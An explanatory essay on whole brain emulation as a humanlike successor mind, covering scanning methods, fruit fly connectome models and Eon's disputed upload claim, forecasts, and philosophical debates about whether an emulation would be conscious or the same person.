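# Whole brain emulations as successors that think as we do

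## What is a whole brain emulation, and why treat it as the closest successor to a human mind?

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain in enough detail to think and behave as that brain's owner would. Nobody has built one of a human. Many writers call such a mind an upload, and the economist Robin Hanson, who has written about them since the 1990s, shortens "emulation" to "em". The idea belongs to neuroscience and computing, but it also interests philosophers and forecasters because an emulation would be a machine with a person's memories and habits of thought. Of the possible successors to biological humans, an emulation would start out thinking most like them.

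The standard technical account is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which proposes scanning a particular brain and building a software model so faithful that it would behave in essentially the same way as the original. A simulation, in their terms, only has to reproduce the right outputs, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal steps that lead to them.

Sandberg and Bostrom also define the difference between simulation and emulation formally. Take a system whose internal state x changes by a rule f under the influence of inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and whose output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, whenever it receives the same inputs from nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling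 of the states. This definition is hard to apply to brains, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and a chaotic system soon diverges from any copy that starts in a slightly different state. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation that met this standard might not do exactly what its original does next week, but it would do something the original could well have done.

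The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may pick up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it will probably invent something plausible. An emulation would recall the event or report having no memory of it. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, even a recording of everything a person saw and did in a lifetime would hold less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses (the junctions between neurons), and that recording would be too small to specify which of some 10²² possible connections they make.

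### From brain to running program

Making an emulation takes three steps: scan the brain, turn the scan into a model, and run the model.

The scan would very probably destroy the brain. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals outward, can be 50 nanometres across or less, so a scanner has to resolve details of around 5 nanometres. Magnetic resonance imaging is the only non-invasive method that Sandberg and Bostrom thought might work even in principle. In living tissue it cannot do better than about 7.7 micrometres, more than a hundred times too coarse, because moving water molecules blur the picture. Technicians would instead fix the dead brain chemically, cut it into ultrathin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues add an earlier stage, in which researchers record the neurons' activity while the subject is still alive.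 A wiring diagram shows which cells connect but not how they behave. The recordings help to fill that gap, and researchers can also test the finished model against them.

In the second step, software lines up the images, traces each cell from slice to slice, finds the synapses, sorts the cells into types and estimates the values that determine how each one behaves, such as the strength of a connection. The result is a database of parts. Neuroscientists must then supply the rules for how each kind of part changes over time in response to its neighbours.

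Running the model means applying those rules over and over on a computer. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson expected that an upload with no connection to the world would "go crazy or attempt suicide". So an emulation needs a body, either a robot or a simulated one in a simulated place, that feeds it sensations and carries out its movements. Hanson thought crude fingers and eyes might be enough for an upload to write novels or do mathematics. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), the roboticist Hans Moravec roughly estimated that a fuller version would take under 10¹⁵ bits for the brain and perhaps a thousand times as much for its body and immediate surroundings. He noted that an equally able artificial intelligence could do without most of those bits, since it would have no body-oriented mind to keep sane.

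### How much detail?

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which a modeller could emulate a brain, from a handful of abstract modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. Near the coarse end, a model treats whole brain regions as units and records which region connects to which. Level 4 includes individual neurons that fire and the changing state of their synapses. Level 5 adds the voltages and ion channels within each cell, level 6 the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules, and level 7 the proteins. More detailed models need vastly more computing power but less understanding of what each region does.

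Whole brain emulation depends on scale separation, which means that small-scale events affect larger-scale ones only in ways that a simple summary can capture. Physicists can model the growth and decay of a laser's light without tracking its atoms, but they cannot simplify a turbulent fluid in this way. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that if the brain lacked scale separation at every level, no practical model could be an emulation. They also cite evidence that stimulating a single neuron can sway a sensory decision, which counts against models built from whole brain regions but not against models that include every neuron.

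In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind their report, the experts settled on levels 4 to 6. Two participants hoped that a coarser model would do, and two others thought that early emulations might have to go down to protein complexes. One participant, John Fiala, judged that level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and that level 6 or finer was probably necessary to reproduce everything the brain's chemistry contributes. Nearly two decades later, Zanichelli and colleagues still class the matter as unresolved. They list hormones and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, among the things that might turn out to be necessary. The next section covers actual progress, which is furthest along in worms and flies.

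### Copying without a theory of thought

None of these steps requires anyone to explain how a brain produces a thought. Hanson compared uploading to porting a program to a new type of computer. "One can port software without understanding it", Hanson wrote, provided one understands the language it was written in. For a brain, that language is the behaviour of small units such as cells and synapses. If the model gets each unit and connection right, the behaviour of the whole should follow, even if the model's builders don't know why.

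Sandberg and Bostrom make the same assumption, but add that researchers would still need to understand enough to know which data matter and to recognise when a model has gone wrong. Hanson also allows for such failures, and imagines models that are not quite good enough because they miss something like the hormonal regulation of emotion.

This matters for the question of successors because nobody would have to write down what the person values. Copying the wiring would also copy the person's kindness, ambition, dislike of the cold, and faults. But people who do not understand a mind cannot do much to redesign it, so Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, assumes that emulations would allow only a limited set of tweaks.

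A learned AI system gets its abilities from training a network on data and rewards. Engineers start with a network of simple artificial units whose connection strengths are close to random. They feed it large amounts of data, which for a language model is mostly text that people wrote, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths until the network predicts the data well. Later rounds of training reward answers and actions that people or automatic checks approve. As with emulation, the engineers need no theory of thought. But emulation reproduces behaviour by copying a brain's inner workings, while training selects for behaviour directly, and the inner workings that result may or may not resemble a brain's.

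### Successor, descendant, replacement

Either kind of mind could become a successor, which here means the kind of mind that comes to hold the influence over the future that humans hold now. A descendant is a successor that people regard as a continuation of humanity, while a replacement takes humanity's place without continuing it.

Writers disagree about what counts as a descendant, so calling a machine one doesn't settle whether it is. Some use the word broadly. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec called intelligent machines that learn human skills and share human goals "children of our minds", without requiring that anyone copy a brain. Hanson took a similar view of AI in general in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on the blog On Memetics, flatly objected to it.

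It is easier to ask about cognitive continuity, the degree to which a successor's ways of thinking, feeling and valuing carry on from human ones. An emulation is close to the upper limit, which makes it a useful extreme case to compare other successors against. Someone who rejects even an emulation as an heir must care about something besides likeness of mind, perhaps a biological body or family descent. Those who accept it then have to say how much of the likeness a successor could lose and still be welcome.

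At least five things could carry over from humans: the mind's architecture, its memories, its values, its way of feeling, and where it came from. A biological child, an emulation on its first day, and a learned AI system compare as follows.

| | Biological child | Emulation, first day | Learned AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A new human brain | A model of one adult human brain, cell by cell | An artificial network, not copied from any brain |
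| Memories | None of the parents' | Most or all of the original's | Nobody's own, though its training text includes what many people recorded |
| Values | Inherited leanings plus upbringing; the child may rebel | The original's | Whatever training instilled, which may or may not match human values |
| Way of feeling | Human | The original's emotional reactions, if the model includes the chemistry behind them | Describes human feelings fluently, without the bodily system that produces them in people |
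| Causal origin | Two people's genes, then a family and a culture | One person's brain | Human writing and the choices of engineers |

The emulation comes out ahead of the child, the usual model of a descendant, on memories and values. Parents do not expect their children to remember the parents' lives or to agree with them. A child does have a living body, a birth and a place in a biological line, which an emulation lacks. The table leaves these out because it compares minds. People who care most about kinship would want them added, and the child would then come out ahead on some of them. Others already disregard them. Laura Spinney's article in The Guardian, *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026), opens with a Silicon Valley dinner. As one guest paraphrased it, the host told a table of AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having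 children biologically, since people could now upload their consciousness instead, which is not currently possible.

The emulation column also assumes that the copying goes well. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's test for emulating an individual, the model's activity should resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's, and the model should retain most of the person's memories and skills, though it could lose some. They treat whether the emulation has experiences and whether it is the same person as separate questions, which is why the entry on feeling covers only reactions.

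The five things also don't always occur together. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, whose makers average the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She is incoherent at first, and her makers need the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error to get her to think steadily. Emma has a human architecture and a human origin but nobody's memories. Bradley and Saad call her an emulation, but on the stricter definition used here she is a borderline case, because she reproduces no particular person.

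### Where the idea came from, and what worried its authors

The comparison in the table holds only at first. Hanson writes in *The Age of Em* that a copied emulation begins with exactly the memories and habits of its source, and that the two have different experiences from then on. After a thousand rounds of copying, in which some copies run faster than others and the owners of the hardware choose which ones to copy again, the latest copy may not resemble the person who was scanned. People who thought about emulation early on saw this, and several were untroubled by it.

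Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea of whole brain emulation to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined synthetic parts gradually replacing brain cells, and to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), in which a central computer stores the citizens' minds and gives them new bodies. Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) gave the idea its first popular technical description. In his adaptation of the book, *After Life* (1989), a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and models the top layer of brain tissue. The patient presses a button to switch that layer's job over to the software and check that nothing feels different. The surgeon then removes the layer and goes deeper, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. Also in 1989, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle wrote a technical report on mapping every connection in a brain with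 electron microscopes, which he thought would be possible in only a few decades.

Moravec expected the uploaded patient to change before long. Thinking a thousand times faster would be unbearably dull, so the patient would soon edit the program to postpone boredom, then enlarge the memory, then take in other people's skills and memories. "In the long run you will remember mostly other people's experiences", Moravec wrote, and saw this as a richer kind of life.

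Hanson argued in a 1994 essay that selection could change which values are common among uploads, even if no one edited them. If anyone could copy a worker quickly and cheaply, the uploads most willing to copy themselves and work for low pay would multiply, and their values would soon become the common ones. Hanson made this forecast conditional on uploads arriving before human-level artificial intelligence. Learned AI systems have instead advanced far ahead of brain emulation, and Bradley and Saad describe progress toward fine-grained emulation of the human brain as modest.

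Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which grew out of an Oxford workshop that Hanson and Merkle attended, turned the speculation into a list of engineering problems, with milestones running from worms to mice to people. The workshop set aside social consequences, identity and ethics. That left open why many people who would welcome an emulation as a descendant would not accept a learned AI system as one, though it is also a product of human minds, and whether that position is consistent. It also left open whether emulations, once successful, would keep the similarity to us that makes them appealing as successors. Hanson singled out a sentence of Moravec's on this point in a 2000 mailing-list post, *Re: Moravec article available*, which says that in the long run survival requires change "in directions not of your own choosing".

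## How close is anyone to emulating a brain?

Neuroscientists have not yet emulated any animal's brain, not even that of a roundworm with 300 neurons. They have complete wiring maps of the worm and the fruit fly, and rough working models of both. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, but several neuroscientists rejected the claim.

Zanichelli and colleagues divide brain emulation into three capabilities: recording the activity of neurons in a living animal, mapping the brain's structure after death, and running a model built from both. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on these. Most figures in the table below are theirs, and the rest are from *Building Brains on a Computer* by the project's leader, Max Schons (2026).

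| | Neurons | Best recording of single cells | Wiring map | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About half, at under 2 images a second | Complete, for about ten animals | Zigzag crawling and basic sensing |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | The top third of the brain, at 8–12 images a second | Complete | Every brain neuron in simple form; tested mainly on feeding and grooming |
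| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 million, at 2 images a second | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Tiny samples from patients | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | 86 billion very simple neurons with guessed wiring, at 1/120 of real speed |

### Recording and mapping

To record many neurons at once, researchers usually alter them genetically so that they glow when calcium flows in, which happens when a neuron fires, and then film them through a microscope. Teams have recorded about 80% of the neurons in a larval zebrafish this way, but the glow changes too slowly to show every spike (a single firing). Electrodes record each spike, but from a few thousand cells at most. Newer indicators respond directly to voltage and are fast enough to show individual spikes. One team used them to film between a quarter and a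 third of a zebrafish larva's neurons at about 200 images a second, though in only one fish.

Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain only if it covers more than 90% of the neurons. No method has yet reached that coverage at single-spike resolution in any species. Even the worm is hard to record, because its head swings and its body twists faster than tracking software can follow. Schons expects that for any brain larger than a cubic millimetre, modellers will have to infer much of the activity from structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

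Mapping has gone better. The first worm connectome, or complete wiring diagram, appeared in 1986 after 15 years of work and cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Much of that money goes on proofreading, because tracing software sometimes splits one neuron in two or merges neighbouring ones.

Schons cites a 2023 estimate for mapping a mouse brain from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million, and proofreading would add $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks three advances could make a map possible in about five years for $100 million. Expansion microscopy swells tissue up to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can see synapses. Protein barcodes give each neuron its own colour. PATHFINDER, Google's AI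 tracing tool, cuts proofreading by a factor of about 80.

For a human brain, Schons estimates about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each later one. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a single electron microscope would need roughly 190,000 years to image the brain. Expansion microscopy with faster optics would take one instrument about 16,000 years, so 16,000 instruments could finish in a year for perhaps $4 billion. The $4 billion estimate depends on combining two techniques that so far work only separately, while Schons assumes current prices. Either way, the images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two trillion gigabytes.

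### The fruit fly model

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu, who is also one of Zanichelli's co-authors, led a team that turned it into a running model the same year. The model treats each neuron as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which has one voltage, V. Left alone, V drifts back to its resting value, and signals from other neurons push it up or down. In its basic form:

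τ · dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + input

Here τ sets how fast the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, resets and sends a signal to every neuron it connects to. The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is

w_ij = W · s_i · n_ij

where n_ij is the number of synapses between them on the map, and s_i is +1 if neuron i excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. Software had predicted these signs from the chemical transmitter that each neuron appears to use. W is a single number shared by the whole brain, and the only one that Shiu's team had to fit. They chose the value at which driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second brought a motor neuron for the fly's mouthpart to about 80% of its maximum rate.

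The team then stimulated simulated taste and touch neurons, switched others off, and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model was right on 91% of 164 predictions. That is a strong result for a model with one fitted number, and it is evidence that wiring alone carries a lot of information about behaviour. But the tests centred on two well-studied circuits, for feeding and for grooming the antennae. The simulated neurons also stayed silent until stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active.

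A living brain learns largely by strengthening, weakening, adding and removing synapses. This fly cannot learn because W, s_i and n_ij never change in the model, so its connections stay the same however many times it tastes sugar.

### Eon's virtual fly

*How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, gave this brain model a body. The engineers combined it with another group's model of the fly's visual system and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. An event in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae, activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. Software then reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain, including two for steering and one for forward speed. A real fly has more than 1,000 such neurons. Controllers already trained to imitate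 real flies turn the commands into leg movements, the body moves for 15 milliseconds, and the loop starts again. In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean itself, and eats.

Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, announced the result in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), calling it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". That figure matches the 2024 brain model's score on its 164 predictions, and Eon's technical account reports no such test of the fly with a body. According to that account, the engineers chose by hand how strongly each signal affects the body, and the visual activity on screen has little influence on what the fly does. Andregg acknowledged that the fly cannot form long-term memories.

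The trained controllers are the main problem with calling this an upload. They already produce the movements for walking and grooming, so the brain model only has to pick an action. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published soon afterwards, suggests that a short script (groom if dusty, eat if touching sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video.

*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, in The Transmitter, describes an experiment by Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington. Brunton's team connected the worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked. Eon set its connections by hand, so the experiment does not replicate Eon's system, but it shows that lifelike movement is weak evidence for the brain model behind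 it. Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly".

Some of the criticism came from people who want uploading to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Hanson, who also advises Eon, reposted Hayworth's comment. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the brain emulation group Carboncopies asked for agreed criteria for success, which the field still lacks.

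In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain of Google Research announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far, in *A connectomics milestone* (2026). It contains 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million connections, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The nerve cord is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord and turns the brain's commands into leg movements, a step that Eon left to trained controllers. Modellers can now try to simulate it too. However, only 40.1% of the connections have proofread neurons at both ends, and a map of one dead animal cannot show how its synapses would have changed.

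### What is missing for a person

The fly model uses the number of synapses between two neurons as a stand-in for the strength of their connection. Electron microscopes show a synapse's shape but little of its chemistry, including which receptors it has. Experiments on the worm suggest that wiring alone leaves out a lot. Researchers activated the worm's neurons with light and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of cells. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, a class of these signalling chemicals. Mouse brains contain 500 to 850 peptides, and researchers have sensors for only a few of them.

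Plasticity, the way synapses change with experience, may be the hardest part to emulate. Some changes last less than a second, while others rebuild the wiring over weeks. High-resolution microscopes destroy the tissue they image, so nobody can watch the same synapses in that detail from one day to the next. The LessWrong essay argues that errors in modeling plasticity would alter a person more than errors in modeling how neurons fire. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, but a small change in chemistry from an antidepressant, a sedative or lost sleep can affect emotion and memory. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for plasticity might therefore seem right at first and gradually become someone else. If so, it would lose some cognitive continuity through faulty engineering, before competition or self-editing had any effect.

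Neuroscientists could work out the rules by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and measuring how they change. The essay estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many they would need.

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI systems. The simulation covered five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120 of real speed. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The chips spent most of their time waiting for data from one another. The essay estimates that a more realistic emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 GPUs and cost roughly $40,000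 an hour.

Even a successful project might not copy a particular person. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first human models would be generic. Such a model would be a borderline case, like Bradley and Saad's Emma.

### Forecasts and the order of arrival

Schons thinks an accurate model of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's, could arrive in three to eight years. If that works, a convincing mouse model might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these dates optimistic and says the mouse model could take ten years longer, the human model could take 20 to 50 years longer, and costs could be up to ten times as high.

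The best-known earlier forecast is a 50% chance by 2064. It comes from Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), though it is sometimes credited to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. Sandberg assumed that emulation needs enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, a way to scan a brain, and enough neuroscience to interpret the scan. He gave each a range of possible dates or values and ran 100,000 random scenarios. Among those in which emulation arrived at all, a quarter had it by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Sandberg advised taking the results "with a great deal of salt", since the ranges were largely guesses.

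The model's median is not very sensitive to the computing data. An earlier version with a different dataset gave 2059. Hanson discussed that date in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* on Overcoming Bias, and objected that Sandberg had computing costs reaching a permanent floor too soon. The larger doubt now is which requirement will be met last. Hardware was the final obstacle in 56% of Sandberg's scenarios and neuroscience in 35%, whereas Schons sees the shortage of biological data as the main problem. Sandberg noted that if neuroscience is the last obstacle, emulation could arrive suddenly after decades of seemingly no progress.

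Learned AI systems already exist and are improving much faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is the time a skilled person would need to do them. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours.

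*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, reviews forecasts of AI that matches people at most economically valuable work. Prediction markets and models based on computing trends point to the 2030s. A large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for a stricter standard, machines that outperform humans at every task. The latest of these forecasts is close to Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

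Emulation could come before human-level AI only if AI progress stalled or governments stopped it while brain research continued. AI will more probably help to build emulations, and it already helps by tracing neurons. The LessWrong essay estimates that even if human-level AI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would take at least about another year. Lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature, preparing a brain for scanning takes weeks, and a careful team would test the whole process on mice first because the scan destroys the brain.

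Andregg presents uploading as a way for people to keep up with superintelligent AI. But if these forecasts are right, learned AI systems will probably have wide influence before anyone can upload a person. For now, emulation is mainly useful for testing what people want from a successor.

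## Would an emulation have a mind, and would it be the same person?

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Mind Uploading* (2014), separates two questions about emulations that people often confuse. One is whether an emulation would be conscious, meaning that being it would feel like something, as seeing red or having a headache does. The other is whether it would be the person whose brain was scanned. A yes to one does not settle the other. Someone's molecule-for-molecule twin would have the same kind of experiences but would be a different person, so killing the original would still be killing someone. An emulation could likewise be fully conscious and yet be a new person.

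### Functionalism and gradual replacement

Functionalists hold that whether a system has a mind depends on how its parts interact, not on what they are made of. This is easy to accept for some mental states, such as belief. A belief seems to be any state that perception produces, that reasoning uses, and that combines with desires to cause action, and a machine could have states like that. It is less obvious that the way green looks to someone can be defined by what it does.

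Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defended the claim for experience too ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). He describes a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which the inputs and the previous states of all the components determine each component's next state and the system's outputs. The description leaves out what the components are made of. Two systems with the same organisation, in corresponding states, are functional isomorphs. Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance is that any isomorph of a conscious system has the same kind of experiences, as long as the description is detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. He thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough for a brain. A perfect emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense,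 which follows the brain's own rules with the states relabelled, is meant to be an isomorph of this kind.

Chalmers argues for the principle by supposing it false:

1. Suppose that an isomorph of a conscious person, built from silicon chips, has no experience at all. Chalmers calls it Robot.
2. Engineers could get from the person to Robot in tiny steps. They swap one neuron for a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, then swap its neighbour, and carry on until no neurons remain. The organisation, and so the behaviour, stays the same throughout.
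3. The person is conscious and Robot is not, so experience must either vanish at a single step or fade over many.
4. It is not credible that it vanishes at a single step.
5. It is not credible that it fades.
6. So Robot is conscious after all.

The argument for step 4 is that a sudden loss of experience would be strange. Replacing one neuron with a chip would wipe out a whole field of experience, and switching between the two would turn the experience on and off. No known fundamental law of nature has jumps like that, and any particular threshold for the loss would be arbitrary.

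For step 5, Chalmers imagines Joe, who is partway along the series and watching a basketball game. Where the original person saw bright red and yellow uniforms and had a throbbing headache, Joe sees tepid pink and feels a slight twinge. But because Joe is an isomorph of the original, he raves about the colours and complains about his head, and on a functional account of belief he believes what he says. He is awake, sane and conscious, yet wrong about nearly everything he feels. Some blind patients also insist that they can see, but unlike Joe, they have impaired reasoning. Chalmers finds it much easier to accept that Robot is conscious than that someone like Joe could exist.

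He offers this as a plausibility argument and concedes that an opponent could accept that Joe is possible, however implausible. The argument also covers only perfect replacements. If neurons do something that no chip can compute, no silicon isomorph exists, and the principle doesn't apply to emulations.

Even if the argument works, it shows only that an isomorph has some experience. To show that the experience would be the same, Chalmers supposes that the silicon version sees blue where the person sees red. If engineers replace the brain a tenth at a time, the experience must change enough to be noticeable at some stage, because ten unnoticeable changes cannot turn red into blue. They could then install the silicon version of that tenth beside the original tissue, with a switch between them. Each flip would turn an apple from red to blue or back in the person's experience, but the person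 looking at it would notice nothing. Chalmers originally thought this was the more powerful argument. He now prefers the one about fading, according to Andreas Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025).

Doing the experiment would not settle the matter. Chalmers knows he would report a steady red, but he would do so whichever theory was true, because his organisation determines what he says. Someone who doubts that chips can feel has little reason to trust the testimony of a person whose brain is partly made of chips. Chalmers also predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains, few will seriously doubt that they are conscious. He is probably right, but familiarity would have that effect whether or not they were conscious.

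### Does the material matter?

The philosopher John Searle held that consciousness is a biological process caused by brains, and that a program does not produce consciousness merely by modelling that process. In his account, as the chips accumulate, you find yourself going blind and want to cry out, but you hear your own voice calmly describing a red object. Unlike Joe, Searle's patient knows that something has gone wrong.

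Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could hold this knowledge. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the replacement, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are having the horrified thoughts. The reply succeeds unless beliefs can be independent of everything physical in the head.

A simpler objection is that a simulated rainstorm is not wet. Chalmers agrees, but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. The dispute is therefore over whether consciousness depends on material, as wetness does, or on organisation, as computing does. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that material matters. Brains evolved to keep bodies alive, and he thinks experience arises from the brain's constant prediction and regulation of a living body. He also argues that a brain, unlike a computer, has no clean division between program and hardware,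 so there is no separate program to copy. A functionalist can answer that an emulation may include a simulated heart, gut and hormones, and can ask what a real metabolism adds beyond its effects on the brain's signals. Seth's side can reply that a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, and nobody has proposed a test that would satisfy both sides.

Mogensen defends biological theorists differently, by showing how they can avoid both step 4 and step 5. Suppose that a particular experience is identical to a certain pattern of activity across neural tissue, much as water is H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. The pattern never changes as the chips go in, so the experience never becomes murkier. Only the pattern's status as brain activity changes. It is definitely brain activity at the start and definitely not at the end, but in between there is no fact of the matter, just as there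 is no exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap.

On this view, Joe does not see pink. It is indeterminate whether he still has the original vivid experience, but he definitely has no other, so he is not clearly mistaken. There is also no single neuron whose replacement ends experience. Robot does end up unconscious while insisting that he is conscious, but Chalmers found that less troubling than Joe's case, because Robot has no conscious subject who could be wrong.

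Mogensen grants that his two assumptions are controversial. The first is that experience corresponds to a brain-wide pattern, which some neuroscientists think and others dispute. The second is that it can be indeterminate whether someone feels anything, which many people find hard to make sense of because a pain seems to be either there or not. His reply also shows only that a biological theory can survive the gradual replacement argument, and gives no reason to believe that neural tissue is special.

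Supporters of integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, argue that an emulation on ordinary chips would have nothing like a person's experience. They identify consciousness with the way a system's physical parts constrain one another, beyond what the parts do separately, and they measure its amount with a number called Φ (phi). In a brain, each neuron acts physically on thousands of others. In an ordinary computer, the simulated neurons are numbers in memory that processors update in batches, and each transistor directly affects only a few others, so Φ for the chips stays very low whatever program they run. On their theory, a machine with one physical unit for every neuron, connected as in the brain, might have experience like a person's.

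Chalmers's argument extends to this case. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does its job, then having fewer and fewer people take on more neurons each. They keep written notes of the neurons' states, until one person does all the work from a pile of paper. This resembles moving from one chip per neuron to one processor for all of them. If the organisation stays the same throughout, experience must again vanish suddenly, fade unnoticed or remain.

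Integrated information theorists can accept that consciousness fades unnoticed, since they already hold that what a system does doesn't determine what it feels. They can also deny that the organisation survives. Chalmers's definition requires a separate physical component for each item on the list, and it is debatable whether a note that changes only when a clerk rewrites it is a component in the same sense as a neuron. The question matters in practice because the large brain simulations built so far run on ordinary processors. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for future revival, reports that some in the field expect an emulation to need "neuromorphic" hardware, which is built to work more like a brain.

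### Mandelbaum's doubts

Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* (2022) that a connectome alone would not reproduce a mind, because it leaves out chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, which can switch whole circuits on or off. He concludes that a believer in emulation must accept either that consciousness depends on biology, so no emulation has it, or that what matters is some functional organisation below the level of neurons, so emulation will need far more data than its supporters hope.

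The second option is less damaging than it sounds, because few of the experts at the 2007 workshop were relying on a wiring diagram alone. McKenzie and colleagues add that existing laboratory methods, such as expansion microscopy, could be developed to map the molecules directly. Mandelbaum's evidence counts strongly against an emulation made from wiring alone, but much less against one that includes the chemistry.

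For the first option, he draws on the philosopher Ned Block. In a classic experiment, people briefly see twelve letters in three rows of four. If a cue then indicates which row to report, they can name three or four letters from any row. Without a cue, they can name only three or four in all. Block infers that people consciously see all twelve letters but can access only a few. He concludes that consciousness cannot consist in information being available for thought and report, as one popular form of functionalism holds. Other researchers dispute that people consciously see all twelve. Even if they do, the result does not count against Chalmers's version of functionalism, on which experience depends on the whole neuron-level organisation, including the parts that never affect speech.

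Mandelbaum's most distinctive worry is that emulations might lack motivation. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. If emulations felt nothing, he argues, they might have no desires, and on many theories a creature without desires cannot have beliefs either. They would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to direct. This could happen to an emulation that leaves out the chemistry behind mood and drive. But a complete one would have internal states that make it get up, look for company and finish its work, whether or not anyone calls those states desires. An observer could not tell from its behaviour whether it felt anything.

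### Would it be the same person?

If an emulation is conscious, whether it is the person who was scanned depends on what keeps someone the same person over time. Chalmers sorts the answers into a few types. Biological theorists say the brain or the organism has to survive. Psychological theorists say memories and other mental states have to carry on, each causing later ones in the right way. Closest-continuer theorists say a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, as long as the relation is close enough.

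Whether the emulation would be the same person also depends on how the uploading happens. A destructive scan, the only kind likely to work in the foreseeable future, leaves no living brain behind, whereas a non-destructive scan would leave the original alive. Gradual uploading would replace the brain piece by piece while the person stays awake, as the robot surgeon does in Moravec's story.

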